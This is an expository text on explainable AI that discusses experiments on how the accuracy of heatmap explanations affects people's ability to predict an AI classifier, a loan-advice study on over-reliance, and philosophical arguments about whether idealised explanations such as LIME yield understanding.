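The 200 online participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The researchers built every curve from 200 points of random ups and downs and added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points long, at a random place. The random part also produced peaks and valleys of about this size, so it was hard to tell from the curve alone which one determined the class. The researchers used the class they had built into each curve as the AI's output instead of running a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be.

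The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the part of the curve that determined the output. It showed where to look, but not whether there was a peak or a valley. One group saw correctly placed heatmaps. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps sideways, so that only 85, 70 or 55% of the marked region lay on the decisive feature.

Participants trained on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each prediction. They then judged 20 new curves with heatmaps but without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used, and two coders compared these descriptions with the real rule.

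| Correctness of the heatmaps | Mean accuracy in the test | Named the right rule | Named a wrong rule | Named no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (51 people) | .690 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% (51 people) | .625 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% (50 people) | .544 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% (48 people) | .525 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .5. The average accuracy of the group shown fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above this level by the seventh training curve and stayed there. The other groups' averages never rose clearly above it during training.

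Even with fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted nearly every curve correctly while others did little better than chance, and few scored near the average. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Someone guessing has a 0.6% chance of doing that. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. About 2% of guessers would get 15 or more, so one or two such scores among these 98 people would not show that anyone had learned the rule.

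Baer and colleagues suggest that once an explanation's correctness falls below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70%, further errors make no difference. They could rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points in participants' accuracy between the 70% and 55% groups, but participants in the 70% group were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy dropped by similar amounts from 100 to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85 to 70% (8.1 points), although only the second drop was statistically significant. A steady decline that ends when people start guessing would produce much the same figures as a threshold.

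### Good predictions from people who could not state the rule

The group with fully correct heatmaps provides the best test of whether people who can predict can also explain, because many of its members learned to predict.

| | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted at least 80% of test curves | 12 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
| Predicted fewer | 2 | 22 | 4 | 28 |

Explaining and predicting were clearly related. Of the 14 people who named the right rule, 12 predicted at least 80% of the curves, compared with 11 of the 37 who did not name it. But almost half of the 23 people who predicted well could not state the rule.

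In the 85% group, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them reached 80% accuracy. This looks like inert knowledge, which people have but fail to use, though the shifted heatmaps are a simpler explanation. A shifted heatmap cuts off part of the decisive peak and includes some irrelevant curve, so it can mislead even a person who knows what to look for. The coders may also have been generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as the right rule.

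Eleven people with fully correct heatmaps predicted well without naming the rule. They may have known how to predict the AI without knowing that it responded to peaks and valleys, much as native speakers can use grammar they cannot explain. In the four-field model, their enabledness was ahead of their comprehension. The test cannot show that their enabledness was deep, because the test curves were of the same kind as the training curves and the heatmaps stayed on screen.

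These participants may also have become good at reading heatmaps without learning much about the AI. Baer and colleagues cite earlier research that separates people's mental models of the subject, of the AI and of the explanation. Their task removed knowledge of the subject as a factor, but they think the scores still reflect both of the other models. Skill with heatmaps cannot fully explain good predictions, though, because the position of the coloured region gave no clue to the class. Anyone who predicted well must have noticed something about the curve inside that region. These participants may still have missed that the AI responded to the peak itself and that the colours only marked it.

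Others may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since few people are practised at describing abstract curves. That would explain why two people named no rule, but it fits less well with the nine who named a wrong one. Still, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) cites AI researchers who observe that people sometimes lack conscious access to their reasons and make up plausible ones on the spot.

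Finally, some of the nine may have used a rule that was wrong but close to the right one. Because a peak begins with a rise and a valley with a fall, someone who answered "Class A" whenever the curve began by rising inside the coloured region would usually be right. They might describe the rule as an upward trend, which the coders counted as wrong.

One written answer per person is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct, and Baer and colleagues recommend interviews or having people think aloud. The usual method of removing the AI's explanation would not work here, because without a heatmap even a person who knows the rule can hardly tell which of the many peaks counts. Researchers could instead ask participants to draw a curve that the AI would put in Class A. People who knew the rule but could not put it into words would draw a peak, while people who relied on an upward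 trend would draw a rising line. Replacing the colours with a plain bracket under the curve would show whose skill depended on the look of the heatmap.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People's own sense of how well they understand is a third measure, and psychologists have long had reasons to distrust it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood how everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, which showed that they had at first overestimated how well they could explain the devices.

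General overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion, because ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people were asked about capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as baking cookies. People seem to judge fairly well whether they know a fact or how to do something, but overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people can often work out how a device functions while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory.

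An on-screen explanation can lead people to overestimate their understanding. An explainee who sees which attributes mattered for one loan decision may feel that they know how the system decides, although they have only read the information on the screen. Baer and colleagues cite a 2021 study of this illusion in XAI as part of the evidence that people often feel they understand more than they can demonstrate.

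Participants rated several statements about the heatmaps, including whether they understood how the AI worked. Of those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody had predicted as many as 80% of the curves correctly, and only 6 of 98 people had named the right rule. During training they had seen the AI's answer after each of 20 predictions, so they had many chances to notice that they were often wrong.

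Not all of these claims were necessarily illusions. A participant may have meant only that the AI uses just one part of the curve, which is true. The question "Do you understand how it works?" does not specify how much understanding is meant, so a person with a rough idea can honestly say yes. Rozenblit and Keil dealt with this by comparing each person's self-ratings from before and after they tried to explain, whereas Baer and colleagues collected only one set of ratings.

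The study also examined whether participants who felt they understood predicted better. Across all four groups, participants' ratings of the different statements correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but hardly at all with accuracy (.24 at most). The ratings had some relation to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations of .28 to .43. Even the highest of these accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores.

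The lack of a correlation in the two lowest groups is weak evidence about people's self-knowledge. If everyone in them had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about .11. The actual standard deviations were .131 and .125, so roughly three quarters of the variance comes from luck, which no rating can predict. The group at 85% is more informative because its members' accuracy differed by more than luck. Their ratings were still mostly unrelated to their accuracy, but with only 51 people, the true correlation could be nearly .3 higher or lower than the measured one.

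Self-reports can also miss differences between ways of explaining. In the Bielefeld experiment, the questionnaire showed no difference between reports and chosen questions, although the final test scores differed.

### Confidence and reliance in the Delft study

*Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a study from Delft University of Technology, examines what people do with the understanding they think they have. In it, 245 online participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They decided alone first, and could change their decisions after seeing advice from an AI that was right about seven of the ten applicants. One group received only the advice. The others could also consult explanations on a dashboard, in a chat with fixed questions, or in a chat that addressed the attributes they had named as important.

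After each decision, participants ranked the three attributes that had influenced them most. The researchers compared this ranking with the order of importance for the model, as calculated by SHAP, an attribution method similar in purpose to LIME. Each of the 11 attributes was worth between 1 and 11 points, with 11 for the most important. In the common form of this measure, the score is

score = (r₁ + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/2) / 21.8

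where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the points for the attributes in first, second and third place, and 21.8 is the highest total possible. A perfect ranking scores 1, and three attributes picked at random score about .59 on average.

People without explanations averaged .79, and all three groups with explanations averaged .88. These groups also rated their own understanding almost identically, at about 4 out of 5. In the abstract of their later article, He and colleagues credit the chat with better understanding, but the difference between chat and dashboard was not statistically significant in either version of the study.

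The rise from .79 to .88 is weak evidence that people understood the model. Participants could see the model's most important attributes on the screen and copy them. The ranking was also supposed to describe their own reasons, not the model's. The rankings they gave before seeing any advice on a new applicant are somewhat better evidence of learning. Aishwarya found that these rankings were closer to the model's in the two chat groups than among people without explanations, and that the chat groups' initial decisions agreed with the model more often. They had apparently learned some of the model's criteria for assessing applicants.

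Explanations did not make participants much better at judging loans. Accuracy was between 62 and 67% in all groups, with no significant difference between them, and below the 70% that people would have achieved by always following the AI. But explanations made participants more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants without explanations kept their own answer 57% of the time on average, while those with explanations kept it only 23 to 29% of the time.

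He and colleagues added a fifth group of 61 people, who could freely ask questions of a chatbot run by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. These participants kept their own correct answers only 11% of the time. Their rankings also differed more from the model's than those of the other groups that received explanations. Some of them asked the chatbot directly whether it considered an applicant creditworthy, which is not a request for an explanation.

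He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggest that the explanations made people feel that they understood the system, and that this feeling made them trust it too much. Consistent with this, among people who saw explanations, those who felt that they understood the important attributes were less likely to keep a correct answer against the AI's advice (r = −.29). But nobody in the study tried to explain the model and then rated their understanding again, so the researchers inferred the illusion without measuring it. One result fits their account badly. People who chatted with GPT-4 over-relied on the AI the most, but did not report more trust than the other groups with explanations. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations, and may simply have become tired of disagreeing.

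The study does show that measured and felt understanding have different consequences. People whose rankings were closer to the model's made more accurate decisions (r = .33), whereas the three self-ratings of understanding were practically unrelated to accuracy (r = .05 to .11). But the people with closer rankings were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong (r = −.30). This makes sense if the ranking partly measures agreement, because a person who weighs an applicant's attributes as the model does will tend to reach the model's conclusions, including the wrong ones.

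### Can a false account give understanding?

Some of the people who predicted the curves well had a false idea of how the AI worked. Whether they understood it depends on whether understanding requires true beliefs. Many philosophers hold that understanding why something happened does, just as knowledge does. Páez reports an example from Duncan Pritchard in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. However coherent his explanation is, he does not understand why the house burned down.

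Other philosophers are less strict about truth. For understanding, Jonathan Kvanvig requires only the central claims of an account to be true and tolerates errors in peripheral ones. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that falsehoods can be an essential part of scientific understanding, because scientists use models that they know to be wrong in some respects. She requires a model to be "true enough" for the purpose at hand. An underground railway map is easier to use because it misstates the distances between stations, but it would be useless if it showed the wrong number of lines.

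Páez applies this pragmatic view to AI. An engineer who explains the collapse of a bridge with Newtonian physics uses a theory that is strictly false, but surely understands why the bridge fell. Páez argues that explanations of opaque models can likewise give understanding without being strictly true. Nobody can give a complete and true causal account of how a large neural network reached a decision, so researchers should stop demanding one and look for simpler models that approximate the network well enough, come with a clear statement of where they fail, and suit the people who have to use them.

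An explanation can be true without being complete, so even if we can't give a complete causal account, the claim that true explanations are out of reach is too sweeping. If a lender's system would have approved a loan at an income of £45,000, that counterfactual is literally true, and anyone with access to the system can check it. The randomness in building neural networks, which Páez also points to, mostly affects training, and a finished classifier will often give the same output for the same input.

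Good predictions are not enough for understanding, even if we relax the demand for truth. Páez distinguishes understanding how the parts of a model depend on one another from *functional* understanding, which covers only the relation between inputs and outputs. He considers the functional kind too limited for XAI. People who have only changed some inputs and observed the results can generalise from them, but have little basis for predicting what will happen in conditions they have not tried. A pattern in old data may also disappear in new data. However, Páez does not require people to be able to explain what they understand. Someone who has watched a mechanical model of the solar system may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without being able to explain it. By his standard, a participant who could not describe the peak might still understand the AI, but one who had only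 learned which answer was usually right would not.

### Fleisher's defence of idealised explanations

The philosopher Will Fleisher, Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends false explanations against critics who regard methods such as LIME as mere rationalisation. Boris Babic and colleagues had argued in 2021 that such methods give people only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand. Fleisher reconstructs the objection as an argument:

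1. An explanation produced by a method such as LIME is a model that computes something different from the original model.
2. It also reproduces the original model's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So these explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to a model that may work very differently, and if the sum reproduced every output, nobody would need the original model. He rejects the third step because it would also discredit much of science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature as if its molecules did not interact. They do interact, and the law's predictions are only roughly right, but students who learn it understand gases better.

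Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealisations, and Fleisher names three benefits of using them. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They show which factors do not matter, as the gas law does by setting the effect of molecular interactions to zero. They also let scientists concentrate on one causal pattern among many. For example, to explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists have used a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

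Fleisher thinks LIME offers the same advantages. In one well-known case, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME's display greyed out the animals and left the snow visible, which showed researchers that the classifier was relying on the background. The weighted sum behind the display misrepresented how the classifier computed its answer, but it led people to an important fact about what that answer depended on.

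This defence works best for people who know they are looking at an idealisation. A physicist knows that molecules interact and roughly when the gas law stops working. Fleisher himself says that flagging depends on a competent user, who recognises that a value of zero is not meant literally. A loan applicant who sees an attribute listed as having no importance may well conclude that it can never matter, when LIME has only shown that small changes to it would not have mattered in this case. The same display could therefore help a developer understand a model and lead a customer to misunderstand it.

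The experiment with the curves illustrates another limit. A misplaced heatmap directs attention away from the pattern that matters, and it is no simpler than a correctly placed one and flags nothing. Fleisher would call this a distortion, so the poor results with shifted heatmaps do not count against his view. They do show how important it is to tell distortions from idealisations, which lay people can rarely do and experts also find difficult. Fleisher concedes that different methods often identify different attributes as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses of such methods may still be rare.

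### What the good predictors understood

A false belief can be excused as an idealisation only if it contributes to a person's success, so it matters whether the participants used the rules they named. Suppose someone said that the AI classified curves by how much they fluctuated overall. The amount of fluctuation is unrelated to the class, so this belief cannot have produced 16 correct answers out of 20. The person must have relied on something else and come up with the stated rule afterwards. They can predict the AI to some extent but have misunderstood why it decides as it does.

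The person who looked for an initial rise is different, because that rule does produce good predictions. It captures part of the truth, since the shape of the curve inside the marked region matters and a peak starts by going up. This is arguably a modest understanding of the AI, true enough for the curves in the experiment. The rule would fail on a curve that rises inside the region and then stays high. Someone who realised that the rule might not cover such a curve would be in a similar position to the physicist who knows the limits of the gas law, unlike someone who confidently answered "Class A".

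Both of these participants named a false rule and predicted well, so neither a strict standard of truth nor their scores can distinguish them. The difference shows only in cases where a participant's false rule and the real one give different answers, and the test contained too few of these, if any, to reveal it. It seems most reasonable to say that people understand a model to the extent that they grasp the pattern behind its outputs and know roughly where their account of it stops working; other errors do little harm.

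Justifying a decision is one purpose that even a useful falsehood cannot serve. Fleisher points out that a bank may owe a rejected applicant the reasons that actually led to its decision. If the bank blames a low income when something else was decisive, it has wronged the applicant, even if the false account would help them predict the bank's next decision.
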